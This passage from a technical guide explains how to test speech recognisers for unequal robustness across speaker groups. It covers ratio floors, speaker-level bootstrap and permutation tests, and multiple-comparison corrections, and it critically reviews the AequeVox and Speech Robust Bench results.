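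Rajan and colleagues point out that a system with a high clean error has little room to get worse, so their method suits recognisers that are already accurate. They also left out the two most extreme slowdowns of their recordings, on which the average error was 0.89 out of 1. Other testers can do the same if they disclose it. Testing several severities and reporting them all also helps, because when a gap appears in moderate noise but disappears in extreme noise, the disappearance is probably due to a ceiling effect and not an improvement.

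### When the best-served group makes almost no errors

Ratios have the opposite problem at the low end. Than writes the ratio in a form that makes this visible.

Ratio = 1 + (difference / best group's error)

If two groups' error rates differ by 2 percentage points, the ratio between them is 1.2 when the better group's error rate is 10%, 3 when it is 1%, and 21 when it is 0.1%. If it is zero, the ratio is undefined. When the better group's error rate is low, a few words can change the ratio a lot. If a recogniser makes 2 errors in 1,000 words for one group and 6 in 1,000 for another, the ratio is 3, but one fewer error for the first group would make it 6.

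The max/min ratio can change a lot when the lowest error rate changes slightly. In Ginjala and colleagues' comparison of 21 first languages, Whisper-small had a ratio of 15, because its word error rate was 14.3% for native French speakers and 1.0% for native Filipino speakers. If the Filipino speakers' rate had been 2%, the ratio would have been about 7. The comparison used Fair-Speech and included any group with at least 50 clips, which can come from just one or two speakers.

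Than's remedy is a floor, a minimum value c for the denominator.

Ratio with a floor = worse group's error / max(better group's error, c)

With a floor of 1%, which raises any lower error rate to 1%, rates of 0.1% and 2.1% give a ratio of 2.1 instead of 21. The tester has to choose the floor, and should do so beforehand, based on which error rates are too low to matter.

Error rates in face recognition tests are often tiny. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, NIST was concerned that an algorithm with near-zero errors for one group and slightly more for another could look worse than an algorithm that is less accurate for both. Its leading candidate for a summary measure divided the highest group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. The geometric mean of four rates, for example, is the fourth root of their product.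 The ISO/IEC (2024) international standard lists the same measure for comparing more than two groups.

Suppose four groups have error rates of 0.2%, 2%, 2% and 4%. The max/min ratio is 20, and NIST's measure, the highest rate divided by the geometric mean, is 3.0. If the best group's rate were 0.4%, the max/min ratio would halve to 10, while NIST's measure would fall only to 2.5. NIST's measure is still undefined if any group's rate is zero, because the geometric mean is then zero. NIST describes the summary measures on its results page, last updated in March 2025, as drafts.

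It is safest to publish every group's error rate before and after the perturbation. Readers can calculate all the measures above from those rates, but they cannot calculate the rates from any of the measures. The amplification ratio is 0.9 in the example, where errors rise from 5% and 10% to 10% and 18%, but it is also 0.9 for a system too inaccurate to use, whose errors rise from 40% and 80% to 50% and 90%. Ginjala and colleagues likewise recommend reporting each group's WER alongside a relative measure.

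### Resampling people instead of clips

A gap of 3 points in one test might be 1 point or 6 points in another test with different speakers. The usual way to estimate this uncertainty is the bootstrap. A computer draws a new test set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, recalculates the gap, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the recalculated gaps form a 95% confidence interval.

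The ordinary bootstrap resamples individual clips as if they were independent. Clips from one speaker are not, because they share a voice, an accent, a microphone and a room, so a recogniser that does badly on one will probably do badly on the others. Consecutive frames of a video are even more alike.

Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, simulated error counts for two recognisers on 3,000 clips, with a true difference of half a percentage point between them. In some versions, errors were correlated within blocks of 30 clips, as if each block were one speaker. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true difference.

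| Correlation within blocks of 30 | Drawing single clips | Drawing whole blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1% | 94.7% |
| 0.05 | 78.1% | 95.2% |
| 0.1 | 69.2% | 94.9% |
| 0.2 | 54.4% | 94.7% |
| 0.4 | 41.2% | 95.9% |

A correlation of only 0.05 between clips in the same block made the ordinary intervals wrong more than four times as often as they should have been. With a correlation of 0.4, the ordinary intervals were less than a third as wide as the valid ones. This agrees with a standard formula, in which a correlation of r in blocks of m clips widens the interval by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r), or about 3.5 here. On two sets of real conversations and meetings, drawing whole blocks gave intervals 1.5 and 2 times as wide as the ordinary ones.

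Liu and Peng compared two recognisers on the same speech. A tester can apply their method to a robustness gap as follows.

1. Draw people at random from group A, allowing repeats, until the draw is as large as the group. Do the same for group B.
2. For each person drawn, take all of that person's clips, both the originals and the altered copies.
3. Calculate each group's clean error and altered error, and from these the robustness gap.
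4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the gaps.

If the whole interval lies above the tolerance τ, the violation is unlikely to be chance. If the whole interval lies between −τ and τ, the groups degrade about equally. If the interval crosses either limit, the test included too few people to show whether the gap exceeds the tolerance.

Ginjala and colleagues calculated the intervals around each group's WER by resampling clips rather than speakers, and used only 200 draws. On clean recordings from Fair-Speech, the intervals for Black and White speakers did not overlap for eight of the nine recognisers. If the intervals were twice as wide, as in Liu and Peng's meeting recordings, they would still not overlap for six recognisers.

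Dooley and colleagues took one frame from each video in Casual Conversations, which removes the dependence between frames of the same video. But their 21,444 images come from a dataset of 3,011 participants, so each participant appears at least seven times on average, and the person is still the right unit to sample.

Clips from different speakers can also have correlated errors if they are about the same topic, and some datasets do not identify the speakers. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (Liu and Peng, 2022) proposes estimating from the data which clips depend on one another, then resampling the resulting blocks. If the speakers are known, grouping clips by speaker is simpler and easier for readers to check.

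The number of people also limits how small a gap a test can detect. Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number n needed in each group, which for a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap to detect and σ is the standard deviation between people. With σ at 15 points, the formula gives their figure of about 35 speakers for a 10-point gap. They describe the test as one-sided, but a one-sided test would need only 28. For a robustness gap, σ is the variation in how much each person's error rises. If that is 10 points, detecting the 3-point gap in the example takes about 175 people per group.

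### Reshuffling the group labels

A permutation test also checks whether the gap could be due to chance. The tester shuffles the group labels among people, recalculates the gap, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of groupings, including the real one, that produce a gap at least as large as the real gap. As with the bootstrap, each person's clips must stay together.

With few people, there are few ways to regroup them, which limits how small the p-value can be. In one comparison of men and women, Rajan and colleagues used 32 clips from eight speakers, four of each sex. Eight people can be split into two groups of four in only 70 ways. The most extreme results are that every woman degrades more than every man, or the reverse. Each is one of the 70 splits, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. If the two groups overlapped at all, the p-value would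 be at least 4/70, or about 0.057, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

Shuffling the 32 clips instead would allow about 600 million splits and could produce a very small p-value, but the evidence would still come from eight people. Medical researchers face the same limit when they assign whole clusters of people to a treatment. *School-Based Sexual and Reproductive Health Services for Prevention of Adolescent Pregnancy*, which describes a trial in Uganda, cites four clusters per arm as the minimum for reaching the 5% level.

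DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* that shuffling labels tests whether the two groups are identical in every respect, whereas a fairness tester usually wants to know whether their averages are equal. If the averages are equal but one group's results vary more, the test can wrongly indicate a gap.

Suppose that noise raises the average error equally in both groups. Group A has 100 people whose degradations have a standard deviation of 5 points, and group B has 20 people with a standard deviation of 15. The measured gap has a standard error of about 3.4 points, mostly because group B is small and varied. Shuffling people between the groups makes B look less variable than it is, so the standard error across the shuffles is only about 1.9 points. The test would therefore give a significant result about 28% of the time, instead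 of the intended 5%.

The remedy is to divide each gap by its own standard error, for the real grouping and for every shuffle.

Studentised gap = (mean degradation of B − mean degradation of A) / √(s²_A / n_A + s²_B / n_B)

In this formula, s is the standard deviation of the degradations within a group and n is the number of people in it. The correction is approximate in small samples. Recruiting groups of equal size largely prevents the problem.

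### Testing many perturbations, severities and groups

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no real gap. A study with four perturbations, three severities and five pairs of groups has 60 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and no gap existed, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 95%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 60 tests and a threshold of 0.05, each p-value must be below 0.0008. Small studies cannot meet a threshold that low, however large the gap.

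| People in each group | Possible groupings | Smallest two-sided p-value | Most tests that Bonferroni allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 1 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0079 | 6 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0022 | 23 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.00016 | 321 |

With four people per group, a permutation test can find a statistically significant gap in a single comparison. If the tester tries two kinds of noise, neither result can remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

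Holm's version, which Dooley and colleagues use, is less strict but gives the same protection. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With four tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on, and the tester stops at the first failure. P-values of 0.001, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.04 give two significant results, because 0.03 exceeds 0.05/2. With Bonferroni's method, only 0.001 would be significant.

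Dooley and colleagues altered each image in 75 ways, using 15 kinds of corruption at five severities. They first tested for any difference among the groups, then compared pairs only where they found one. Both tests rank all the results and compare the groups' ranks, which limits the influence of extreme values. But with more than five million images, even trivial differences can be statistically significant, so readers also need to see how large each gap is.

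Both corrections are stricter than necessary when the tests overlap, as they do when the same speakers appear at every noise level. A permutation test can allow for this overlap if the tester applies each shuffle of the group labels to all conditions at once and records the largest studentised gap. An observed gap counts as significant if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. *Permutation‐based multiple testing corrections for P‐values and confidence intervals*, a simulation study of trials with seven or 14 clusters per arm, notes that permutation methods are exact at any sample size, whereas standard formulas are probably biased with as few as seven clusters.

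Picking the worst-served and best-served groups after seeing the results is also a form of multiple testing. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the usual summary measures, including the difference and the ratio between the highest and lowest groups, overstate gaps on average. If seven groups of 25 speakers have the same true WER, and speakers vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, each group's measured rate has a standard error of 3 points. The expected difference between the highest and lowest groups is then about 8 points, compared with about 3.4 points if there were only two groups. The overstatement is worst when there are many groups and some are small.

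The ordinary bootstrap does not correct the upward bias in the measured gap. Each resample keeps the sampling error of the original data and adds more, so the confidence intervals centre on a figure that is too high. Lum and colleagues suggest measuring the variance between groups instead, because the bias in that measure is easy to calculate.

Expected variance between measured rates = true variance between groups + average sampling variance of the rates

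The tester subtracts the last term once for the original sample and again for the noise that the bootstrap adds. When Lum and colleagues applied this to real income data, gaps that were significant under the usual measures no longer were. Their exact formulas are for yes-or-no outcomes, such as a missed face. For WER, a tester would have to estimate each group's sampling variance from the variation between speakers.

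A tester can avoid much of this by choosing one main comparison before running the system, with two groups, one perturbation and one severity at which the best-served group still does reasonably well. The signed difference between two groups chosen in advance does not have the upward bias that Lum and colleagues describe, and a single test needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The remaining comparisons can suggest gaps to check on new speakers.

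## Testing speech recognisers without transcripts

By 2021, software testers knew two ways to test a speech recogniser without transcribing every recording. One was metamorphic testing, which *DeepCruiser* (2018) did by changing the volume, speed and clarity of recordings. The other was differential testing, which means giving the same recording to several recognisers and comparing their transcripts. *CrossASR++* (2021) does this with speech synthesised from text.

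Neither tool compared groups of speakers. AequeVox combined the two ideas, applied them to recordings of real people and added a comparison between groups. Rajan and colleagues released it in October 2021 and presented it at a software engineering conference in 2022. They used it to test commercial recognisers from Google Cloud, IBM Watson and Microsoft Azure.

Those recognisers are now old. In October and November 2026, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues compared eleven current recognisers for live dictation (*Beyond Word Error Rate*, 2026). None came from IBM or Microsoft, and Google's entry was Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. The AequeVox results are therefore useful as a demonstration of the method, but not as a guide to products on sale today. The *Replication Package for AequeVox* (2022) contains the scripts and all the original and altered recordings, so testers can still reuse them.

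### Eight ways to alter a recording

In the table, x is the original sound wave, y is the altered one, and θ (theta) controls how severe the change is.

| Perturbation | What happens to the recording | Settings of θ, mild to severe |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | y = x + a × noise, where a depends on the SNR, θ | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 |
| Amplitude | y = θ × x | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 (also 2.0, which is louder) |
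| Clipping | Scale x to lie between −1 and 1, cut off everything beyond ±θ, then rescale | 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 |
| Drop | y = 0 in a random θ% of the 20-millisecond pieces | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 |
| Frame | y = 0 in a random 10% of the θ-millisecond pieces, never two in a row | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 |
| Low-pass filter | Multiply the sound at frequency f by 1 / √(1 + (f/θ)⁴) | 900, 800, 700, 600, 500 Hz |
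| High-pass filter | Multiply the sound at frequency f by 1 / √(1 + (θ/f)⁴) | 500, 600, 700, 800, 900 Hz |
| Slowing | y(t) = x(θt), so the clip lasts 1/θ times as long | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 |

To add noise at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio, the tester scales the noise before mixing it with the speech. The documentation for PyTorch's *torchaudio.functional.add_noise*, a function in a machine-learning library, gives the scaling factor:

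a = √[(power of speech / power of noise) × 10^(−SNR/10)]

If the speech is 4 times as powerful as the noise and the tester wants an SNR of 10 dB, the tester multiplies the noise amplitude by √(4 × 0.1), or about 0.63, which makes the noise quieter.

The result depends on which part of the clip the tester uses to measure speech power. If half of a clip is silence and the tester averages over all of it, the measured power is half that of the speech. Noise added at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB is then at 13 dB while the person is talking, so speakers who leave long silences get an easier test. *SQuTR* (2026), a benchmark of spoken search queries, trims silence from both ends of the clip before measuring. This leaves in the pauses between words, which matter if one group hesitates more.

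Rajan and colleagues list their SNR settings without a unit. At the harshest setting, the speech is 1.6 times as powerful as the noise if the settings are in decibels, and twice as powerful if they are plain ratios. The mildest setting is the same either way, because 10 dB means a ratio of 10.

The filters imitate speech that has lost its high or low frequencies. The low-pass filter at 500 Hz reduces sound at 4,000 Hz, which matters for consonants such as "s", to 1/64 of its amplitude. Drop and Frame imitate a poor connection. Drop can remove several neighbouring pieces and leave a long gap, whereas no gap in Frame lasts longer than θ.

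Changing the amplitude changes only the volume. The ratio of speech to background noise stays almost the same, so a recogniser that adjusts for loudness should hardly be affected. Rajan and colleagues describe θ as a sampling frequency, which implies that slowing a clip also deepens the voice. At θ = 0.5, the clip takes twice as long and the pitch falls by an octave.

### From two transcripts to a flag

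AequeVox compares a base group with another group, using two recognisers and one perturbation at one setting.

1. Both recognisers transcribe each original clip. AequeVox counts the smallest number of word changes that would turn one transcript into the other, and divides it by the number of words in the longer transcript.
2. It averages this disagreement over all of a group's clips, which gives d.
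3. It does the same with the altered clips, which gives dᵀ.
4. The group's degradation is D = dᵀ − d.
5. If the base group's degradation exceeds the other group's by more than the tolerance τ, AequeVox flags the base group.

Suppose one recogniser prints "please send the nurse to room nine" and the other prints "please send a nurse to room nine". They differ in one word out of seven, so the procedure records a disagreement of 14% without determining which is right.

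In the example Rajan and colleagues use to explain the method, the distance between the two transcripts rises from 2 to 4 for one group and from 4 to 25 for another. The degradations are 2 and 21, a difference of 19, so AequeVox flags the second group at any tolerance below 19. The groups already differed by 2 before the alteration, but AequeVox excludes that gap because it compares only the increases.

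The researchers made each group the base group in turn and used all three pairs of recognisers: Microsoft with IBM, Google with IBM, and Microsoft with Google. They left out the two slowest speeds, which leaves 39 settings across the eight perturbations. Any two groups therefore have 117 measured gaps (39 settings times 3 pairs of recognisers). The researchers checked each gap at all four tolerances, from 1 to 15 points, and added up the flags.

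### When disagreement misleads

The number of word changes between two transcripts has a fixed relationship to the number of errors in each. If the recognisers make e₁ and e₂ errors on a clip, then:

|e₁ − e₂| ≤ word changes between the transcripts ≤ e₁ + e₂

If one recogniser makes 3 errors and another makes 5 on the same recording, their transcripts can differ by 2 to 8 word changes. If noise raises the errors to 10 each, the range becomes 0 to 20. A perturbation can therefore make both recognisers much worse while reducing their disagreement.

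Disagreement falls when both recognisers make the same mistake. Suppose that in a quiet room one correctly transcribes "room nine" and the other prints "room wine", and that in noise both print "room wine". The number of errors has doubled, but the disagreement has dropped to zero, so AequeVox would record an improvement.

Different recognisers can make the same mistakes for several reasons. *ASR in German* (2022), which analyses errors common to several recognisers, expected them to come from shared training data or poor test recordings. Another possible source is mistakes in the transcripts of public benchmarks, since two recognisers tuned to the same benchmark could learn the same wrong answer. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) proposes a measure of how often a recogniser reproduces a transcript mistake instead of the words spoken.

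Two recognisers can also leave out the same words. When Mansoor and colleagues tested recordings with several people talking in the background, word error rates were between 38.7% and 94.9%, mostly because of missing words. If both recognisers miss the second half of a sentence, comparing their outputs shows no disagreement about that half. If both print nothing, the formula divides zero by zero, so the tester needs a rule for that case.

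Recognisers may fail on the same clips more often for some groups than for others. Mansoor and colleagues found that 21 of their 220 non-English clips had a word error rate above 30% with all eleven recognisers. Of these, 14 were in Emirati Arabic and 6 in Saudi Arabic. The recognisers may have made different mistakes on these clips, so their transcripts may still have differed. But if they made the same mistakes, disagreement between them would understate the errors most for the speakers they transcribe least accurately.

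Disagreement can also overstate errors, because recognisers write numbers differently. Mansoor and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR used words for 68% of the numbers that should have been in digits, while two recognisers from AssemblyAI changed more than 40% of number words into digits. One recogniser might write "room nine" and another "room 9", and both would be right. Subtracting the disagreement on clean audio removes this effect as long as noise does not change how each recogniser writes numbers.

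Later researchers have tried to turn disagreement into an estimate of the error rate. In *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics*, Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2025) used a second recogniser's output as a stand-in for the human transcript. They ranked 41 recognisers by accuracy and compared each one's output with that of the most accurate other recogniser. Using recordings that did have transcripts, they trained a model to estimate the number of word errors from this comparison and a score for how well the text matches the sound. In one set of tests, the estimates were off by about 1 word on average, against 3.1 words without the stand-in. The estimates got worse with less accurate stand-ins, so the best choice is the most accurate other recogniser available.

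Waheed and colleagues did not check whether the estimates are equally good for men and women, or for native and non-native speakers, and their results give some reason to worry that the estimates are less accurate for some groups. For NVIDIA's recogniser Canary-1b, the estimated word error rate was 6.4% on noisy audiobook recordings (true rate 4.1%) and 12.1% on accented speeches from the European Parliament (true rate 23.2%). The estimates therefore showed a difference of 6 points between the two sets, when the real difference was 19. If they also overstate the lower error rate and understate the higher one when comparing two groups in one test, they will hide most of the gap.

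### The listening test

A reported failure is evidence of a fault in the recogniser only if people can still understand the altered recording. In *ASTER* (2023), which alters recordings to test how recognisers handle stuttering, about 31% of reported failures were false alarms, so people had to check the reports.

Rajan and colleagues recruited 200 raters through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The raters heard an original recording, then altered copies in order of increasing severity, and scored how comprehensible each copy was compared with the original, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (just as comprehensible). The lowest average score was 6.78, for the slowest speed, and 34 of the 41 perturbation settings scored above 7. The researchers concluded that people can understand speech altered by any of the perturbations.

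Averaged over the eight perturbations, the raters' scores fell only slightly with severity, from about 7.6 at the mildest setting to about 7.1 at the harshest. Lengthening the holes in the Frame perturbation from 10 to 50 milliseconds lowered the score by less than 0.1. Raters may have marked down anything that sounded odd without judging how many words they had missed. They had also just heard the original, so they already knew what the speaker was saying. A better check would be to have listeners who have not heard the original write down the words.

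Rajan and colleagues left out the two slowest speeds, where the recognisers failed almost completely. They suggested that the slowing itself, not the recognisers, might have caused the failure. But their raters found those recordings comprehensible, so the ceiling effect is the better reason for leaving them out.

All the recordings in the listening test came from one woman, a native English speaker chosen at random, so the test cannot show whether noise or filtering makes a man's voice, or a Korean accent, harder for people to understand than hers. If it does, part of a robustness gap comes from information lost in the recording, and no recogniser could fully remove the gap.

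There is evidence that testing a recogniser on one voice does not show how well it works for all speakers. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) reports the error rates of people and a recogniser for each speaker in two sets of phone calls. The two rates were correlated across speakers, at 0.65 and 0.73, so speakers who were hard for the machine tended to be hard for people. The calls had no added noise, but the differences between speakers would probably remain if noise were added.

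In the experiments in *Too Good to Be True* (2026), recognisers trained on large amounts of noisy data consistently outperformed human transcribers on speech that software had cleaned of noise. Testers who discard every clip that people find unintelligible may therefore discard some that a good recogniser could transcribe.

### Men and women

Rajan and colleagues report that speech from women produced 528.57% more errors than speech from men. An error here is a comparison in which recognition degraded more for one sex than for the other by at least the tolerance, not a misrecognised word. They counted 176 such errors against women and 28 against men.

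| Tolerance | Flags against men | Flags against women | Women / men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 12 | 92 | 7.7 |
| 5 points | 8 | 53 | 6.6 |
| 10 points | 5 | 21 | 4.2 |
| 15 points | 3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Total | 28 | 176 | 6.3 |

A gap above 15 points counts four times, once at each tolerance, while a gap of 3 points counts once. The 176 flags come from 92 of 117 possible gaps. Ten of these 92 were above 15 points and account for 40 of the flags. Three gaps that large went against men. The direction is the same at every tolerance, but the ratio falls by more than half from the smallest tolerance to the largest, so "528%" doesn't describe the small gaps or the large ones.

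The recordings come from the RAVDESS collection, in which 24 professional actors speak with a neutral North American accent in various emotional tones (Livingstone and Russo, 2018, *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*). The actors say only two sentences, "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door" (*Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli*).

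The 32 clips that Rajan and colleagues used came from eight of these actors, so each sex contributed 16 clips of six words, or 96 words. One extra word of disagreement moves a group's average by about 1 point, enough to trigger a flag at the smallest tolerance. Of the 92 gaps against women, 39 were between 1 and 5 points, or roughly one to five words.

The 117 gaps also come from the same 32 clips, so they are not independent evidence. With only four speakers of each sex, the gap can barely reach statistical significance. The result justifies a larger test with more varied sentences, but it is weak evidence about women's voices in general.

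The next table breaks down the flags by perturbation for each of the researchers' three comparisons. The "Other languages" column is the average over six groups of non-native speakers.

| Perturbation | Men | Women | Native English | Other languages | UK Midlands | Nigerian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0 | 24 | 5 | 120 | 5 | 43 |
| Amplitude | 0 | 27 | 81 | 29 | 8 | 40 |
| Clipping | 0 | 24 | 4 | 128 | 50 | 3 |
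| Drop | 0 | 21 | 8 | 74 | 4 | 33 |
| Frame | 1 | 13 | 14 | 71 | 13 | 19 |
| Low-pass filter | 0 | 45 | 39 | 109 | 4 | 34 |
| High-pass filter | 9 | 20 | 114 | 69 | 1 | 51 |
| Slowing | 18 | 2 | 47 | 52 | 8 | 16 |

Slowing reverses the pattern between the sexes, with 18 flags against men and 2 against women. Pitch may be the reason. If slowing deepens the voice, a man's voice drops below the range recognisers usually process, while a woman's moves towards the range of men's voices. Rajan and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also left out the two slowest speeds, so the total includes fewer settings of the only perturbation that affected men more.

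The low-pass filter, which removes high tones, produced 45 flags against women and none against men. Women's voices are generally higher, so the filter may remove more of what identifies their words. When the researchers counted only the settings that scored at least 7.2 in the listening test, flags against women halved to 88 and those against men stayed at 28, so the ratio fell from 6.3 to 3.1.

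### Accents from seven languages

For accents, Rajan and colleagues used recordings from the Speech Accent Archive, in which people with many different first languages read the same English paragraph. They took one clip of about half a minute from each of 28 speakers, four for each of seven first languages, including Ganda, a language of Uganda.

| First language | All flags | Microsoft and IBM | Google and IBM | Microsoft and Google | Flags at settings scoring 7.2 or more |
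|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 312 | 36 | 131 | 145 | 246 |
| Indonesian | 311 | 64 | 98 | 149 | 225 |
| Gujarati | 406 | 126 | 147 | 133 | 166 |
| French | 413 | 128 | 123 | 162 | 240 |
| Ganda | 844 | 369 | 325 | 150 | 509 |
| Russian | 853 | 303 | 361 | 189 | 329 |
| Korean | 1,086 | 388 | 342 | 356 | 687 |

The researchers report that non-native speakers had 109% more errors than native speakers, meaning an average of 652 flags per group against 312. "Non-native speakers" is too broad a label for this result, because three groups account for most of the difference. Korean, Russian and Ganda speakers had between 2.7 and 3.5 times as many flags as native English speakers, while Indonesian speakers had one flag fewer. Without those three groups, the non-native average is 377, or 21% above the native figure.

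The result also depends on which two recognisers the tester pairs. With Microsoft and IBM, the average non-native group had 6.4 times as many flags as the native speakers. With Microsoft and Google, it had 1.3 times as many, and Gujarati speakers had fewer than native speakers. Disagreement does not show which recogniser failed, so a buyer of Microsoft's recogniser could not tell from these numbers whether it would get worse for Ganda speakers in noise.

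Noise produced 5 flags for native English speakers and an average of 120 for the other groups. But volume changes produced more flags for native speakers than for any other group, and volume changes and the high-pass filter together account for 195 of native speakers' 312 flags. A change of volume should not affect one accent more than another unless some clips were quieter to begin with, so the volume result may reflect the recording levels of four people.

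When the researchers counted only the settings that listeners rated at least 7.2, the average non-native group had 46% more flags than native speakers, down from 109%. Gujarati, Indonesian and French speakers had fewer flags than native speakers. The Korean, Russian and Ganda groups still had more, which is the best-supported part of the result.

### Nigerian and UK Midlands speakers

The comparison between Nigerian English and English from the UK Midlands uses the least speech. Each group had four speakers with one clip each of 3 to 6 seconds, so neither group contributed more than 24 seconds of speech. The Nigerian speakers received 239 flags, 157% more than the 93 for the Midlands speakers.

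The two groups come from separate collections, so accent is confounded with recording conditions. Clipping accounts for 50 of the 93 flags against the Midlands speakers but only 3 against the Nigerian speakers, whereas changing the volume accounts for 8 and 40. The effects of both perturbations depend on how loud a recording is and how much its loudness varies, so this pattern is consistent with a difference in recordings. The Nigerian speakers also had more flags for noise, lost pieces of audio and both filters, which is consistent with an effect of accent.

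### Finding the words that disappear

A flag shows that recognition degrades more for one group than for another, but not which words a developer should work on. AequeVox has a second procedure that finds those words using only one recogniser and no transcript.

AequeVox counts how often each word appears in the recogniser's output for a group's original recordings, then counts again for the altered recordings at every setting of a perturbation. For each word, it subtracts the lowest altered count from the original count. If the drop exceeds a limit, ω (omega), it lists the word as not robust. In the researchers' example, the fragile word is "brother", which appears 16 times in the original output and once with the loudest noise, while "nice" goes from 25 to 23 and "is" from 33 to 32.

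If the recogniser misses "brother" in one place but prints it by mistake in another, the count stays the same and doesn't show the loss. Taking the lowest of several counts makes drops look larger than they usually are, because it selects the setting where the recogniser happened to do worst.

Averaging the drop over all words gives another way to compare groups. Each comparison uses only one recogniser, so it shows which product is responsible for any gap.

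| First language | Google | IBM | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.21 | 1.03 | 0.47 |
| Indonesian | 1.07 | 1.48 | 0.36 |
| Gujarati | 1.17 | 1.35 | 0.48 |
| French | 1.21 | 1.38 | 0.40 |
| Ganda | 1.51 | 1.94 | 0.66 |
| Russian | 1.64 | 1.70 | 0.63 |
| Korean | 1.55 | 1.92 | 0.87 |

The figures are occurrences lost per word. With four speakers in each group, a word that occurs once in the paragraph should appear four times in the original output, so a drop of 1.92 is nearly half. All three recognisers lost more words for Korean, Russian and Ganda speakers than for native English speakers. This agrees with the count of flags and does not depend on how the recognisers are paired. For speakers of the other three languages, only IBM's recogniser did clearly worse than it did for native English speakers.

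Rajan and colleagues also tested whether the words that the procedure had listed as not robust to noise really are fragile. For each recogniser, they picked some of these words and some whose count had not dropped at all. They wrote simple grammars that placed the words in new sentences, such as "Karen loves plastic straws" and "Robert loves bags of concrete". A computer voice from a different company read out 50 sentences of each kind. They added noise at the harshest setting and counted the sentences in which the recogniser got the chosen word wrong.

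| Recogniser | Errors with robust words, out of 50 | Errors with fragile words, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0 | 23 |
| Google | 0 | 15 |
| IBM | 21 | 30 |

For Microsoft and Google, the procedure clearly separated robust words from fragile ones, in new sentences and with a new voice. For IBM, 21 of the supposedly robust words (42%) failed, compared with 30 of the fragile ones. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the two lists were equally fragile, so the list for IBM's recogniser is much less useful.

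All three results come from synthetic voices, which limits them. *ASDF* (2023), a later differential testing tool that also uses synthetic speech, cautions that recordings of people might give different results. Noise may make a recogniser miss different words when a Korean speaker says them than when a synthetic voice does, and developers would want to know which words it misses for Korean speakers.

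## Testing speech recognisers against correct transcripts

AequeVox can show that two recognisers disagree more in noise, but not which one is wrong. With correct transcripts, a tester can calculate each recogniser's word error rate for every group, before and after each perturbation. Two large studies do this. Shah and colleagues presented Speech Robust Bench at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, and Ginjala and colleagues published a test of nine recognisers in April 2026.

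### 114 conditions and a gender gap that changes sign

Shah and colleagues start from clean recordings of English audiobooks (LibriSpeech), Spanish audiobooks and TED talks. They add real background noise at 10 to 40 dB, simulate room echo, change the speed, pitch and volume, and apply filters and studio effects such as chorus. They also replace the speakers with synthetic voices, and include real recordings that are already difficult, such as accented speech, meetings and dinner parties. The full set has 114 conditions.

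When a recogniser's degradation is averaged over conditions, each rise in word error rate (WER) is divided by an estimate of how much the condition harmed the sound quality. A mistake on a nearly clean recording therefore counts for more than a mistake on a badly damaged one.

NVIDIA's Canary-1b was the most accurate recogniser on clean speech, with a WER of 6.0% against 8.0% for the large version of Whisper. It was less robust than Whisper, with an average adjusted rise of 17.5 against 13.0, and was especially sensitive to echo and to changes of speed and pitch.

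Shah and colleagues then compared the sexes on five datasets. On average, the recognisers made more errors on women in LibriSpeech and the Spanish audiobooks, and more errors on men in the TED talks, Common Voice and AMI, a collection of recorded meetings. The gap was largest in the Spanish audiobooks.

The same recognisers processed all the English datasets, and women's voices are on average higher than men's in any large collection. A fixed weakness with women's voices should therefore have produced a gap in the same direction each time. The reversal suggests that much of the gap comes from who the speakers are and what they say. The reversal could also come from gaps on the unperturbed audio, which Shah and colleagues include in their log ratios.

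TED talks show the same reversal on a smaller scale. In *No Pitch Left Behind*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023) trained a recogniser on TED talks and tested it on two other sets of talks. The WER was 8.5% for women and 10.8% for men in the set of 27 talks, but 8.7% for women and 6.6% for men in the set of 12. They suspect that accents explain the reversal. Ten of the 12 speakers in the smaller set were American, whereas in the larger set the men had accents from Northern Europe to Kenya and most of the non-American women were native speakers of English.

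Studies often disagree about whether speech recognisers work worse for women or for men. Herron and colleagues list four studies in which women get worse recognition than men, four in which they get better recognition, and three in which the result depends on the subgroup. They note that recognisers tested on the same data usually disadvantage the same groups, so they attribute the contradictions to differences in data and method. The AequeVox result, in which noise and filters mostly affected women, comes from a single dataset of eight actors.

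A gap between women and men that appears in only one dataset is weak evidence of a general difference. A tester can check it by repeating the comparison on a second dataset and by matching the women and men on accent.

### Voice pitch as a cause of gender gaps

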